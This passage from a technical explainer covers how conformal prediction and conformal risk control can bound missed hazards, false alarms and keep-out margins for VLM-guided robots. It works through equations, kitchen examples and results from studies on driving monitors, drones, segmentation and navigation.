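When the loss is the share of a scene's constraints that the robot misses, a missed burner adds 1 to the total if it is the only hazard in the scene but only 0.2 if there are four others, although it is equally dangerous in both cases. A developer can give dangerous constraints more weight, as long as the weights in each scene add up to 1. An average loss of 10 percent also doesn't show whether the robot misses a tenth of the constraints in every scene or all of them in a tenth of scenes.

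A constraint is missing either because the VLM never named it or because the threshold removed it, so the average loss is the sum of the losses from these two causes. The first part measures how much a better prompt or camera could reduce the loss, and the second measures how much a looser threshold could.

### What "everything else" means for a moving arm

In a text system, "everything else" means the user shouldn't rely on the listed answers. A robot has to turn it into a motion command, and the experiments with these methods don't cover that step. Taken literally, "everything else" includes any constraint the model might have overlooked, so the robot has to treat the whole workspace as off-limits and stop.

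Stopping works if the robot queries the VLM before it moves. If the VLM's answer arrives when the glass is already above the keyboard, stopping leaves the glass there. Also, if flags were as common as in Mouzouni's tests, a robot that stopped at every flag would hardly move.

Slowing down is less disruptive but doesn't satisfy a constraint to stay out of a region. Reducing the speed from 0.4 to 0.05 metres per second increases the time the glass takes to travel 20 centimetres from half a second to four seconds. That leaves time for another query or for a person to step in, but if neither happens, the water still passes over the laptop.

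The third option is a default clearance, such as staying 20 centimetres away from every object the depth camera detects and never passing above one. This protects the laptop even if the VLM has not recognised it. It doesn't help with a wet floor, which has no height, or with a child who needs more than 20 centimetres of space. CoSMO, the method that updates its bound after deployment, also needs a default like this for hazards in categories it has not yet discovered.

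The effect on the error rate depends on how often the flag appears when it should and how often the fallback then prevents the violation. Let f be the share of sampling failures that the robot flags, and c the share of those flagged failures in which the fallback satisfies the missing constraint. Then

P(miss) ≤ p₀ × (1 − f × c) + (1 − p₀) × α_sel.

With p₀ = 0.08, α_sel = 0.01, f = 0.75 and c = 0.8, the bound is 4.1 percent, below the 5 percent target. If the robot only slows down, c is zero for keep-out regions and the bound is 8.9 percent. If it always keeps the default clearance, f is 1 and the bound falls to 2.5 percent, but the arm may then find no route across an ordinary cluttered counter, even when carrying a dry sponge. The developer also has to measure f and c on labelled scenes, and c is likely to be lowest for hazards that the depth camera can't detect.

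## How can missed hazards be bounded without flooding the robot with false constraints?

A robot can meet a marginal coverage target while missing every hazard. If 95 percent of scenes are safe, for example, one that always answers "no hazard" meets a 95 percent target. Bounding the miss rate on hazardous scenes alone prevents this, but usually causes more false alarms.

Let π be the share of scenes that are hazardous, c_h the coverage among them, and c_s the coverage among safe scenes. If overall coverage is exactly 1 − α, then π × c_h + (1 − π) × c_s = 1 − α, and rearranging gives

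(1 − α) − c_h = ((1 − π)/π) × (c_s − (1 − α)).

When 5 percent of scenes are hazardous, the factor (1 − π)/π is 19. If overall coverage is exactly at a 90 percent target, 92 percent coverage among safe scenes implies 52 percent among hazardous ones, and 94 percent implies only 14 percent.

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) uses this identity to explain results from drug research. In one dataset, 8 percent of the compounds had failed clinical trials for toxicity. With a single threshold and a 90 percent coverage target, the prediction sets included "toxic" for only 4.2 percent of the toxic compounds. Separate thresholds for the two labels raised this to 94.6 percent, but the average set grew from 0.99 to 1.75 labels out of two.

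### A threshold for hazards alone

Suppose the kitchen robot asks its VLM about each object on the counter, "Must the glass avoid the space above this?", and p is the probability the VLM gives to "hazard". The nonconformity score of that answer is 1 − p. The developer now calibrates only on the n_h scenes whose correct answer is "hazard", and sets the threshold q̂_h to the k-th smallest of their scores, with n_h replacing n in the formula for k.

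The robot enforces the constraint whenever 1 − p ≤ q̂_h, or in other words whenever p ≥ 1 − q̂_h.

The rank argument still works, because the hazardous scenes in an exchangeable collection are exchangeable among themselves. A new hazardous scene is equally likely to take any rank among the n_h + 1 hazardous scenes, so

P(robot enforces the constraint | hazard) ≥ 1 − α.

Statisticians call this label-conditional coverage. With 39 hazardous scenes and α = 0.1, k is 36, so the cut-off is the fourth-lowest hazard probability the VLM gave to a real hazard. If that probability was 0.07, the robot enforces the constraint for every object with a hazard probability of at least 7 percent. Labelling more safe scenes can't change this cut-off, but the developer needs safe scenes to measure how many false alarms it causes.

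The minimum calibration set size now applies to the hazards alone, so with eight labelled hazards and α = 0.1, the robot would treat every object as a hazard. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes a compromise in which labels with similar scores share a threshold. The bound then holds on average across those labels.

### One bound for all hazards can hide a whole type

A 10 percent bound on missed hazards still allows all the misses to fall on one type of hazard. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how unevenly a VLM can perform. The benchmark pairs safe and unsafe versions of the same motion, such as putting rubbish in the bin and putting a ring in the bin. A VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, decided from the instruction and a camera image whether the robot could go ahead.

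| Hazard type | Hazards caught (%) | False alarms in safe versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100 | 5 |
| Fire | 100 | 33 |
| Privacy | 100 | 0 |
| Injury to people | 93 | 22 |
| Food | 75 | 0 |
| Chemical | 73 | 13 |
| Property | 0 | 0 |

Only 5 of the benchmark's 51 risk scenarios concern property. A monitor that missed all five and caught everything else would have a miss rate of 9.8 percent, so it would satisfy a 10 percent bound.

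A lower cut-off would not easily solve the problem. In one example, the judge gave throwing away valuables a risk score of 0.10, the same score it gave to harmlessly placing an object near a power outlet. Any cut-off that catches the loss of the valuables therefore also blocks the harmless placement. A separate threshold for property hazards would also need more examples, because with only five, the error bound cannot be lower than 1/6.

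### Why no method can promise coverage for every image

The laptop's owner would prefer a bound that holds for the counter in front of the robot, not just for a type of hazard. Vovk showed that this is impossible unless the developer makes further assumptions, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof.

Suppose a method guarantees 90 percent coverage for every image, whatever the distribution of scenes. Take any image, such as a bare counter, and any answer, such as "hazard". Now imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in that, in one scene in a million, the robot meets exactly this image and the right answer is "hazard". In that world, the method must answer "hazard" for the image with at least 90 percent probability, because the image practically never appears otherwise.

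The odd case has at most a 0.1 percent chance of appearing among 1,000 calibration scenes. The calibration data can therefore almost never be used to tell which world the robot is in, so the method must also answer "hazard" in the real world with at least 89.9 percent probability. As the odd case becomes rarer, this minimum approaches 90 percent. The same reasoning applies to every image and every answer, so the monitor would have to warn about nearly everything.

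Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, examine the weaker requirement of 1 − α coverage for every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A developer can meet it by lowering the overall error rate to α × δ, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most α. For groups of 5 percent and α = 0.1, this requires 99.5 percent overall coverage. They prove that no method can do substantially better, so a developer who wants usefully small prediction sets has to name the groups in advance.

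Localized conformal prediction adapts the threshold to each scene by giving more weight to similar calibration scenes. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), the basic version guarantees only marginal coverage. In practice it comes close to coverage for each input, but no theorem establishes how close for a finite number of examples.

### A localized monitor for driving

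Marques and colleagues combined localization with separate thresholds for safe and unsafe paths. In their driving monitor, the VLM receives the camera image with the planned path drawn on it. A linear probe uses the VLM's hidden state to estimate how likely the path is to end in a collision, and UMAP, a standard algorithm, reduces the same hidden state to a two-dimensional point.

To find the threshold for "unsafe" in a new frame, the software weights each unsafe calibration frame by exp(−d/h), where d is its distance from the new frame on the map and h sets how fast the weight falls. A frame at distance h counts 37 percent as much as one at distance zero, and a frame at 3h counts 5 percent. The local threshold is the 90 percent quantile of the weighted scores.

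This local threshold alone has no guarantee, so the software computes a correction from a separate batch of calibration frames. It subtracts the local threshold from the score of each unsafe frame, takes the k-th smallest difference, as in ordinary conformal prediction, and adds it to every local threshold. For example, if the local threshold is 0.70 on a crowded street and 0.40 on an empty one, a correction of 0.05 raises them to 0.75 and 0.45. The monitor then warns when the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.25 on the crowded street or 0.55 on the empty one. The software repeats the procedure for the label "safe".

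The data were 40,455 frames from 30 simulated scenarios involving sudden braking, pedestrians on the road, and walls. The researchers used 19,528 frames for the probe, the map and the local thresholds, and 5,606 for the correction. The remaining 15,321 test frames, 2,489 of them unsafe, came from scenarios held out from calibration. The table shows the results in percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, with a coverage target of 90 percent.

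| Version | Qwen: unsafe frames caught | Qwen: false alarms | Qwen: both labels in set | Cosmos: unsafe frames caught | Cosmos: false alarms | Cosmos: both labels in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM's own answer | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| VLM's raw probabilities | 20.1 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 78.1 | 37.3 | 43.9 |
| Full monitor | 89.6 | 51.8 | 37.6 | 88.4 | 44.5 | 33.6 |
| Without localization | 77.5 | 27.7 | 18.6 | 80.5 | 30.4 | 21.3 |
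| Without the probe | 99.2 | 95.6 | 89.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 89.3 |
| Without the two-dimensional map | 84.3 | 41.6 | 28.3 | 82.4 | 37.9 | 26.8 |
| Without separate corrections per label | 70.9 | 15.4 | 6.1 | 66.7 | 11.9 | 5.2 |

The full monitor raised the share of unsafe frames caught from 4.6 to 89.6 percent with Qwen, but it also warned about 51.8 percent of safe frames. Only about a quarter of its alarms were true (2,230 true and 6,647 false). With Cosmos, the share was 28 percent. That share depends on how common danger is. In the test, 16 percent of frames were unsafe. If 1 percent were, as might be the case on quieter roads, fewer than 2 percent of the alarms with Qwen would be true.

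The version without the probe, which used the VLM's own probabilities, was valid but useless as a monitor because it caught nearly every unsafe frame by warning almost all the time.

The version without localization has a label-conditional guarantee of 90 percent if the frames are exchangeable, yet it caught only 77.5 percent with Qwen. Exchangeability clearly failed, because the test scenarios were new, neighbouring video frames resemble each other, and the 856 unsafe frames in the correction batch represent far fewer independent situations. A bound for one label can fail when deployment differs from calibration, even if overall coverage looks fine. The full monitor came close to its target on the same frames, but no theorem guaranteed this, and Marques and colleagues report that the results are sensitive to the settings of the map and the weights.

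It is also unclear how much localization improved the monitor's ability to tell safe from unsafe paths, because the versions in the table that caught more unsafe frames generally raised more false alarms too. The non-localized version might have raised a similar number of false alarms if its cut-off had been lowered until it also caught 89.6 percent of unsafe frames, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

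### When a false alarm is worth its cost

A developer who can put a price on both errors could choose the cut-off directly. Let c_miss be the cost of a missed hazard and c_false the cost of a spurious constraint. If the hazard probability is p, ignoring the hazard costs p × c_miss on average, and enforcing the constraint costs (1 − p) × c_false. Enforcing it is cheaper when

p > c_false/(c_false + c_miss).

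If a needless detour costs 1 and a ruined laptop costs 99, the robot should enforce the constraint at any probability above 1 percent.

This rule minimizes the average loss only if p is the true probability. Suppose the VLM assigns a probability of 0.5 percent to a group of scenes of which 20 percent are actually hazardous. The robot then ignores the hazard, with an average loss of 19.8 per scene, when enforcing the constraint would have reduced it to 0.8. Bounding the miss rate avoids this problem because a threshold based on labelled hazards moves down when the model underestimates them. But the bound ignores the size of the losses, so meeting it may require thousands of detours to save one cheap mug. The loss-minimizing rule may miss most hazards if they are rare and hard to recognize.

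Measured error rates let us weigh misses against false alarms without trusting the probabilities. With Qwen, the full driving monitor missed 259 unsafe frames, while the version without separate corrections missed 724. The full monitor caught 465 more unsafe frames but raised 4,671 more false alarms, or about ten for each additional unsafe frame caught. On these data, it is the better choice if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1 percent of frames were unsafe, a miss would have to be about 190 times as bad.

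The robot can also ask a person, at a cost of c_ask. If the person answers correctly, asking has the lowest expected cost when c_ask is less than both p × c_miss and (1 − p) × c_false. With the costs above and c_ask = 0.2, the robot should ask when the hazard probability is between 0.2% and 80%. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov use a similar model in which a wrong decision about a compound costs 5 and a laboratory test costs 0.5. There, sending uncertain compounds to the laboratory turned a net loss into a net gain.

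### Learning unsafe regions from people who stop the robot

Label-conditional bounds need labelled hazards, which people can often supply without writing down any rules. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot, usually in simulation, and stops it when its behaviour becomes unsafe. Each stopped run gives one flagged state, such as a drone's position, orientation and speed.

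The software computes the distance from each flagged state to its nearest flagged neighbor. It takes the k-th smallest of these distances as a radius r, with k given by the usual formula. The suspected unsafe region contains everything within r of a flagged state. Feldman and colleagues prove that this region contains the next flagged state with probability at least 1 − α, even though the same data define both the region and its radius. A refined version also uses distances to safe states, which reduces false alarms.

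Because each unsafe run supplies a single state, the bound applies to whole runs. At most a fraction α of the runs the person would have stopped pass without a warning, on average over possible sets of flagged runs. With 25 flagged runs, the lowest possible α is 1/26, or 3.8 percent. A warning counts as a success even if it comes at the moment the person would have pressed the button, so the person should stop the robot early enough to leave time for braking.

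In one simulation, a drone whose planner didn't know about four obstacles crashed in 52 percent of flights. The researchers built a region from 25 crashes with α = 0.1. Whenever the drone's plan entered this region, a backup controller steered it towards the path of an earlier safe flight, and the collision rate fell to 14 percent. When they instead made the region a keep-out zone for the original planner, 32 percent of flights still crashed. The drone flew around the edges of the region and hit the corners of obstacles, where the calibration data contained few crashes. A kitchen robot that enforces a learned keep-out region could have the same problem, because the constraint changes where the arm goes.

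One of the researchers flagged 52 of 100 simulated flights, and the group then tested the backup controller in 30 real flights on six routes. The real drone flew higher over a table and avoided flying through a ladder, as the labels required. A region based on such labels reflects the judgement of the person who gave them, and it doesn't cover kinds of failure that never occurred while that person was watching.

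### Refusing harmful interventions

Missed hazards can sometimes be bounded without many false alarms. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) studies a language model that rewrites a robot's instructions while the robot works. More specific wording often helps, but in unfamiliar scenes it can make the robot fail at tasks it would otherwise complete. Harm here means a lower success rate, not an injury.

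A small network predicts how much rewriting the instruction will help. The system rewrites it only if the prediction exceeds a threshold calibrated solely on cases where rewriting did harm. Allowing a harmful rewrite corresponds to missing a hazard, and refusing a helpful one to raising a false alarm.

With α = 0.1, the system went ahead in 9.3 percent of harmful cases in simulation, compared with 38.9 percent when it accepted every rewrite with a nonnegative prediction. On a real arm, the share fell from 61.1 to 2.2 percent. The share of helpful rewrites it went ahead with fell only slightly, from 70.2 to 67.8 percent in simulation and from 100 to 99.6 percent on the arm.

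In simulation, this threshold caught about as many harmful cases as the driving monitor caught unsafe frames, but its false-alarm rate was 32 percent, compared with the monitor's 52 percent. On the arm, the false-alarm rate was below 1 percent. The likely reason is that the network's predictions separated the two groups better than the driving probe's did. Refusal also has little downside here because the robot continues with the original instruction. The guarantee covers only scenes and instructions like those in the calibration set.

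### Blocked tasks and disabled filters

False alarms add up when a robot checks many objects. If each of ten harmless objects has a 10 percent chance of triggering a spurious constraint, and the errors are independent, the robot enforces at least one spurious constraint in 65 percent of scenes. Several such constraints together can block every route across the counter.

People may respond by switching the filter off. Suppose that a share s of hazards occur while it is off and that the robot then misses all of them. The total miss rate can be as high as

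(1 − s) × α + s.

With α = 0.05 and enough false alarms to raise s to 20 percent, this comes to 24 percent. With α = 0.1 and s = 2 percent, it is 11.8 percent, so the looser bound protects the laptop better. These values of s are invented. Nobody in the experiments described here could disable the monitor, so the experiments don't show how many false alarms people would tolerate.

The robot can reduce the disruption by stopping when the prediction set contains only "hazard" and taking a detour when the set is uncertain and contains both labels. Label-conditional coverage limits hazard-only sets to at most a share α of safe scenes, because these sets omit the correct label. In the driving test with Qwen, about 65 percent of alarms came from sets containing both labels.

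Developers can also choose a different α for each type of hazard, and some methods that update the threshold after deployment account for some errors being worse than others. Developers might accept a 20 percent miss rate, which requires only four labelled examples, for water above a cookbook, but no more than 1 percent for boiling water near a child.

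## How much must a keep-out region grow to cover the real hazard?

A robot can identify the right hazard and still fail to avoid it, because the region it enforces covers only part of the object. If the segmentation model misses the front of the laptop, the safety filter lets the glass pass over the keys outside the region. Engineers usually add a margin around the region, but a wide margin can block the only route. In the earlier counter example, with the laptop against the wall, the glass can get past only if the margin is at most 27 centimetres.

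Ordinary conformal prediction can set a margin if every region counts as either right or wrong. Conformal risk control, used earlier to bound the share of missing constraints, also handles regions that are partly right. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which bounds the average of almost any loss that falls as the region grows.

### Choosing the inflation

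Let λ be the inflation, for example the number of centimetres by which the software extends a region in every direction. In each of n labelled scenes, the engineer measures the loss, such as the share of the laptop left uncovered, at every λ. The loss must never exceed a maximum B, and at the largest λ it must be at most α. The second condition is easy to meet, because a region that fills the whole workspace leaves nothing uncovered.

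Let R̂(λ) be the average loss over the calibration scenes. The engineer takes the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

If the scenes are exchangeable, the expected loss in a new scene is at most α. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction.

With n = 200, B = 1 and α = 0.05, the average calibration loss must satisfy

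R̂(λ) ≤ (201 × 0.05 − 1)/200 = 0.04525,

or about 4.5 percent. The following invented figures show the effect.

| Inflation | Average share of the laptop uncovered | Passes at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 11.0% | no |
| 2 cm | 6.8% | no |
| 4 cm | 4.7% | no |
| 6 cm | 3.9% | yes |

An inflation of 4 centimetres meets the target on the calibration scenes but fails the rule, so the robot uses 6 centimetres. This extra caution is small. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 4.0 percent here, if the scenes are independent and the loss changes smoothly with λ. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the rule can still be tightened somewhat.

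### Why the loss must fall as the region grows

The proof starts from the assumption that the engineer has also measured the loss in the new scene. The engineer could then find λ′, the smallest inflation at which the average loss over all 201 scenes is at most 5 percent. Under exchangeability, the new scene is equally likely to be any of the 201, so its expected loss at λ′ is also at most 5 percent.

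The new scene's loss is unknown, so the rule uses the worst possible value, B, in its place. This makes the chosen inflation at least λ′. Since enlarging the region never increases the loss, the new scene's loss at the chosen inflation is no higher than at λ′, and the bound follows.

The last step fails for a loss that can rise with λ. One example is the share of the forbidden region that contains no hazard, which usually rises as the margin widens. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show how badly the method can fail, using an artificial loss that is an independent coin flip at every setting of λ. Suppose the coin is fair, α is 0.1, and there are 20 calibration scenes. The rule accepts any setting with at most one loss in the 20 scenes, and each setting has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of passing. Among a million settings, about 20 pass by luck, and whichever of them the engineer picks still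 has an expected loss of 50 percent.

An engineer can restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each λ with the largest loss at that λ or any greater one. This gives useful margins only if the loss was already nearly monotone. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves more generally that the excess over α depends on how much the loss changes, on average, when one scene enters or leaves the calibration set. The estimated excess for the share of falsely marked pixels in images of colon polyps was only 0.007 percentage points with 500 calibration images. The coin-flip case is therefore a reason for concern about erratic losses and very fine grids of settings. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) likewise gives a guarantee for a grid of settings if the calibration set is large enough relative to the grid.

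### What counts as covering a hazard

Suppose a robot carrying a plastic bag must avoid a stove that fills 9,500 pixels and a knife that fills 500. If the keep-out region covers the stove but misses the whole knife, the pixel loss is 500/10,000, or 5 percent. With 200 calibration scenes like this one, the 4.5 percent limit on average loss allows the region to miss the whole knife in nine scenes out of ten, as long as it always covers the stove.

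The same errors rank differently under other losses. The table assumes a camera looking straight down, with each pixel covering a width of 5 millimetres, and a knife 40 centimetres from the stove.

| Error | Uncovered pixels | Objects less than 95% covered | Farthest uncovered point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole knife | 5% | 1 of 2 | 40 cm |
| 1 cm strip along the stove's front | 2.4% | 0 of 2 | 1 cm |
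| Last 3 cm of the knife | 0.5% | 1 of 2 | 3 cm |

Pixel loss suits a wet floor, where every uncovered patch is about equally dangerous. For separate objects, a whole-object loss is safer because a small knife counts as much as a large stove. But this loss still ignores any uncovered part smaller than the chosen limit, even the tip of the knife's blade.

If the engineer uses the distance from the keep-out region to the farthest uncovered point of a hazard as the nonconformity score, the conformal threshold is a margin that covers every hazard completely with probability 1 − α. However, a missed knife counts as a 40-centimetre error. If the model misses the knife in clearly more than 5 percent of scenes, then at α = 0.05 the robot must keep about 40 centimetres from every marked hazard, which would block the route past the laptop.

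Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that an engineer can bound several losses at once by computing an inflation for each and using the largest. The robot could, for example, keep the average pixel loss below 5 percent and the average share of missed objects below 2 percent. For rare hazards such as knives, the engineer should again calibrate only on scenes that contain them.

Medical images show how fast the margin can grow. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) widens predicted masks by repeated dilation, which adds a thin ring of pixels each time. These are the average results for PraNet, a model that outlines colon polyps.

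| Target share of images | Required share of each polyp | Dilations | Final area relative to the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 6 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 23 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 90% | 41 | 3.1 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 69 | 4.8 |

Covering five more images in every hundred required a wider margin than covering almost all of each polyp, probably because PraNet missed most of the polyp or marked the wrong place in a small group of images. Mossina and Friedrich point out that dilation can reach distant missed areas only with a large margin. Where a model rarely makes such errors, a small margin is enough. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026), a two-pixel margin contained the true outline of a farm field with 80 percent probability.

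Uniform dilation needs only the finished mask. If the segmentation model outputs a probability for each pixel, the engineer can instead lower the cut-off for including a pixel. This can recover an object far from the predicted mask, but it also picks up noise. In a test on polyp images, when the region had to cover 99 percent of each polyp in 90 percent of images, lowering the cut-off produced regions nine times the size of the original mask, compared with 1.8 times for dilation. When only 90 percent of each polyp had to be covered, the two methods were about equal.

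Some masks should shrink rather than grow. If a VLM marks where on the counter a robot may put down a hot pan, the dangerous error is including a pixel that doesn't belong. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) limits such errors by eroding the mask's edge or raising the score a pixel needs to be included.

### From pixels to metres

The physical width of a margin set in pixels grows with distance from the camera. For a camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, one pixel at distance Z covers a width of Z/f. With f = 600, ten pixels cover 1.7 centimetres at one metre and 5 centimetres at three metres.

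Widening the mask before converting it to 3D can also put part of the margin on the wrong surface. A pixel just outside the laptop's raised screen may show the wall half a metre behind it, so the software places that part of the margin on the wall. The engineer should therefore convert the mask to 3D points first and then add a margin in centimetres.

The depth reading can add error by shifting the points along the camera's line of sight. One solution is to calibrate separate margins for mask and depth errors and add them. If a 2-centimetre margin fails to cover mask errors in at most 5 percent of scenes, and a 3-centimetre margin fails to cover depth errors in at most 5 percent, a 5-centimetre margin fails to cover the combined error in at most 10 percent.

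Calibrating the final region is less wasteful. For each labelled scene, the engineer measures the laptop's actual position and records the largest distance from any point on it to the computed region. This distance includes errors from the mask, the depth reading and the camera's assumed position, so one threshold covers them all. The labels take more work because someone has to measure objects in the room instead of outlining them in a photo.

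Depth errors are dangerous when they make a hazard appear farther away than it is. *KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026) calibrates this error for vehicles in tunnels and mines, where smoke and dust degrade the laser scanner. The score is the measured distance to the nearest wall minus the true distance. *KEPT* computes separate margins for four levels of visibility, which the software estimates by comparing the number of returning laser pulses with the number expected from its map. The vehicle can use a small margin where the view is clear and a large one in smoke. A kitchen robot could do the same for steam or shiny surfaces.

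The bound in *KEPT* applies to each map cell, so with a 90 percent target, one unsafe cell in ten may lie outside the keep-out region. As with pixel loss, these cells could form a hole in a single wall. Kim and Kim's margin also leaves out the distance between the vehicle and the centre of its cell, which can reach 8.7 centimetres in a grid of 10-centimetre cubes. Leaving it out may be acceptable in a tunnel, but the distance is more than the 8-centimetre width of the glass.

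### One margin for a whole room

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) requires the margin to work for a whole room. Its four-legged robot uses a pretrained model that draws 3D boxes around chairs. The nonconformity score for a room is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes contain every visible chair from every sampled viewpoint. One bad view can therefore determine the score, but the bound holds whichever of those viewpoints the planner chooses.

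For an 85 percent target, the margin was 0.73 metres on each side of a box. Averaging the errors over viewpoints instead gave a margin of 0.02 metres. The researchers tested both margins in 30 real room layouts with four to eight chairs. With the larger margin, the robot avoided collisions in 90 percent of trials. With the smaller one, it hit a chair in half of the trials, and in every trial it mistook some occupied space for free space.

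The robot removes much of the 0.73-metre margin as it moves, because it treats a spot as occupied only if the enlarged boxes from all views so far include it. This is safe because the bound covers all viewpoints at once, so if it holds, no view excludes a real chair. A fixed camera above a kitchen counter would have only one view, so the full margin would remain, and it is wider than the 0.6-metre strip in which the arm can move. The figure applies to that detector and those chairs, so a tabletop robot would need its own calibration.

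*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) fits an ellipsoid to each obstacle and multiplies all its axes by a calibrated factor, so the margin is proportional to the obstacle's size. With a factor of 1.2, an obstacle that extends 50 centimetres from its centre gets a margin of 10 centimetres, and one that extends 5 centimetres gets 1 centimetre. This works well if errors grow with the size of the object. Depth errors generally don't, so small hazards may need a larger factor than large ones.

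### When the label determines the clearance

The required distance also depends on the type of object. In the semantic maps of Sundarsingh and colleagues, a wheeled robot had to stay 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and 0.5 from trees. In each one-metre map cell, the most restrictive label in the prediction set determined the clearance, with one metre added for the size of the cell.

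In one scene, trees partly hid a person, and the most likely label for the person's cell was "tree". The calibrated set contained "tree", "person" and "free space", so the robot kept 5 metres away instead of 1.5. If such clearances leave no route to the goal, the robot explores until better views shrink the sets.

The score for each environment should be its largest map error over every path the robot might take. Nobody can test every path, so the researchers sampled ten in each of 50 calibration environments. They also used the stricter guarantee, which allows a 10 percent chance of a bad calibration set. For a 95 percent target, only the largest of the 50 scores can then serve as the threshold.

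They compared the method with two baselines in 61 simulated test environments. One baseline used the most likely label, and the other built its sets from the map's raw probabilities.

| Planner | Target | All true labels in their sets | Missions completed safely | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 75 m |
| Calibrated sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 72 m |
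| Calibrated sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 70 m |
| Sets from raw probabilities | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 70 m |
| Sets from raw probabilities | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66 m |
| Sets from raw probabilities | 85% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 63 m |
| Most likely label only | none | 10.2% | 65.6% | 49 m |

Missions succeeded more often than the maps were correct because many labelling errors are harmless. A robot that mistakes a car for a truck only keeps a greater distance than necessary, and an error far from the robot's path has no effect.

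Much of the calibrated planner's advantage over raw probabilities came from greater caution. With an 85 percent target, it had almost the same path length as the raw-probability planner with a 95 percent target, and their success rates differed by about one mission in 61. Calibration also made the results roughly match the target. A developer who asked the raw-probability planner for 90 percent would have got 77 percent.

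The guarantee assumes that the sensor returns a reading for every object within range, and the planner treats cells without readings as free. The guarantee would not cover a clear glass vase that the depth camera can't see. Success rates also fell in a separate test in environments unlike those used for calibration.

### Risk fields without calibration

The most direct way to turn a hazard identified by a VLM into a 3D region currently has no such bound. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) give a VLM the task and a camera image. The VLM can reject the task, for example if it involves putting a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise, it lists pairs of objects and the relation to avoid for each pair, such as "avoid above" for a cup and a laptop.

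Much as in Brunke and colleagues' system, the software locates both objects in 3D and, for "avoid above", extends the laptop's points upwards into a pillar. But instead of fitting a surface around the pillar, it counts the points in small cubes of space and blurs the counts to get a smooth density ρ. The boundary of the forbidden region lies where the density equals

ρ_ref = β × (median density at the hazard's points),

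with β between 0 and 1. A function Γ converts density into a measure of proximity:

Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref/ρ(x))/κ.

Γ is 1 on the boundary, below 1 inside it and above 1 outside. κ controls how far from the boundary the field affects the robot's motion. To account for the size of the cup, the software evaluates Γ at the corners and face centres of a box around it and uses the lowest value.

The choice of β acts as a hidden margin. For a wide pillar with evenly spread points, blurring halves the density at the true edge, so β = 0.5 puts the boundary there. If the blur has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, β = 0.1 moves the boundary 2.6 centimetres outwards and β = 0.01 moves it 4.7 centimetres. A value above 0.5 leaves part of the hazard uncovered. The designers choose β without tying it to a measured error rate.

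In simulation, the system completed 81 percent of tasks without entering a hazardous region, compared with 52 percent for a controller that avoided only collisions. These figures include harmless variants of the tasks. When the arm moved a cup near a laptop, the system completed 70 percent of runs, but only 60 percent without a violation. On a real arm, all five runs with the cup and four of five with a dripping steak were safe and successful, compared with one of five for the collision-only controller in each case. Five runs are far too few to establish a low failure rate, because even if all five succeed, the true rate could be as high as 45 percent at 95 percent confidence.

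Conformal risk control could provide the missing bound, because the region grows as β falls. An engineer would label the true hazard regions in a few hundred scenes, measure the share of the hazard left uncovered at each β, and pick the largest β that satisfies the method's rule. The most conservative setting would have to forbid the whole workspace, so that at least one setting always qualifies.

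If the VLM never names a hazard, there is no region to enlarge. GPT-4o, the model in these robot experiments, missed 25 percent of hazards with an ordinary prompt and 7.5 percent with the structured list of relations. But the list raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate from 0.7 to 23.6 percent. Like other sampling failures, these misses set a lower limit on the error rate the engineer can promise, whatever the value of β, unless the robot treats the whole workspace as off-limits.

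## What happens to the bound when deployment differs from calibration?

The bounds described so far hold only if new scenes are exchangeable with the calibration scenes. Moving the robot to another building breaks this assumption, and taking a different route through the same kitchen can break it too. The robot still computes prediction sets in the usual way, so nothing in its output shows that the bound no longer applies.

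### How exchangeability breaks

| Cause | Example | Does a new calibration set help? |
|---|---|---|
| New buildings and objects | The robot moves from a home to a laboratory with open flasks | Yes, until the next move |
| Lighting | A lamp reflects off the laptop's screen in the evening | Yes, if it includes evening scenes |
| New VLM version or prompt | A provider updates the model without changing its name | Yes, and the old images and labels still work |
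| Correlated frames | The same glare hides the laptop in 100 frames in a row | Only if each episode counts as one case |
| The robot's own behaviour | A detour shows the laptop edge-on, a view missing from the calibration set | Only until the new threshold changes the route again |

A developer who knows about a model update can run the new version on the stored calibration images and compute a new threshold without further labelling. If the provider doesn't announce an update, the developer can notice the change by running the model on a fixed set of scenes every day and comparing the confidences.

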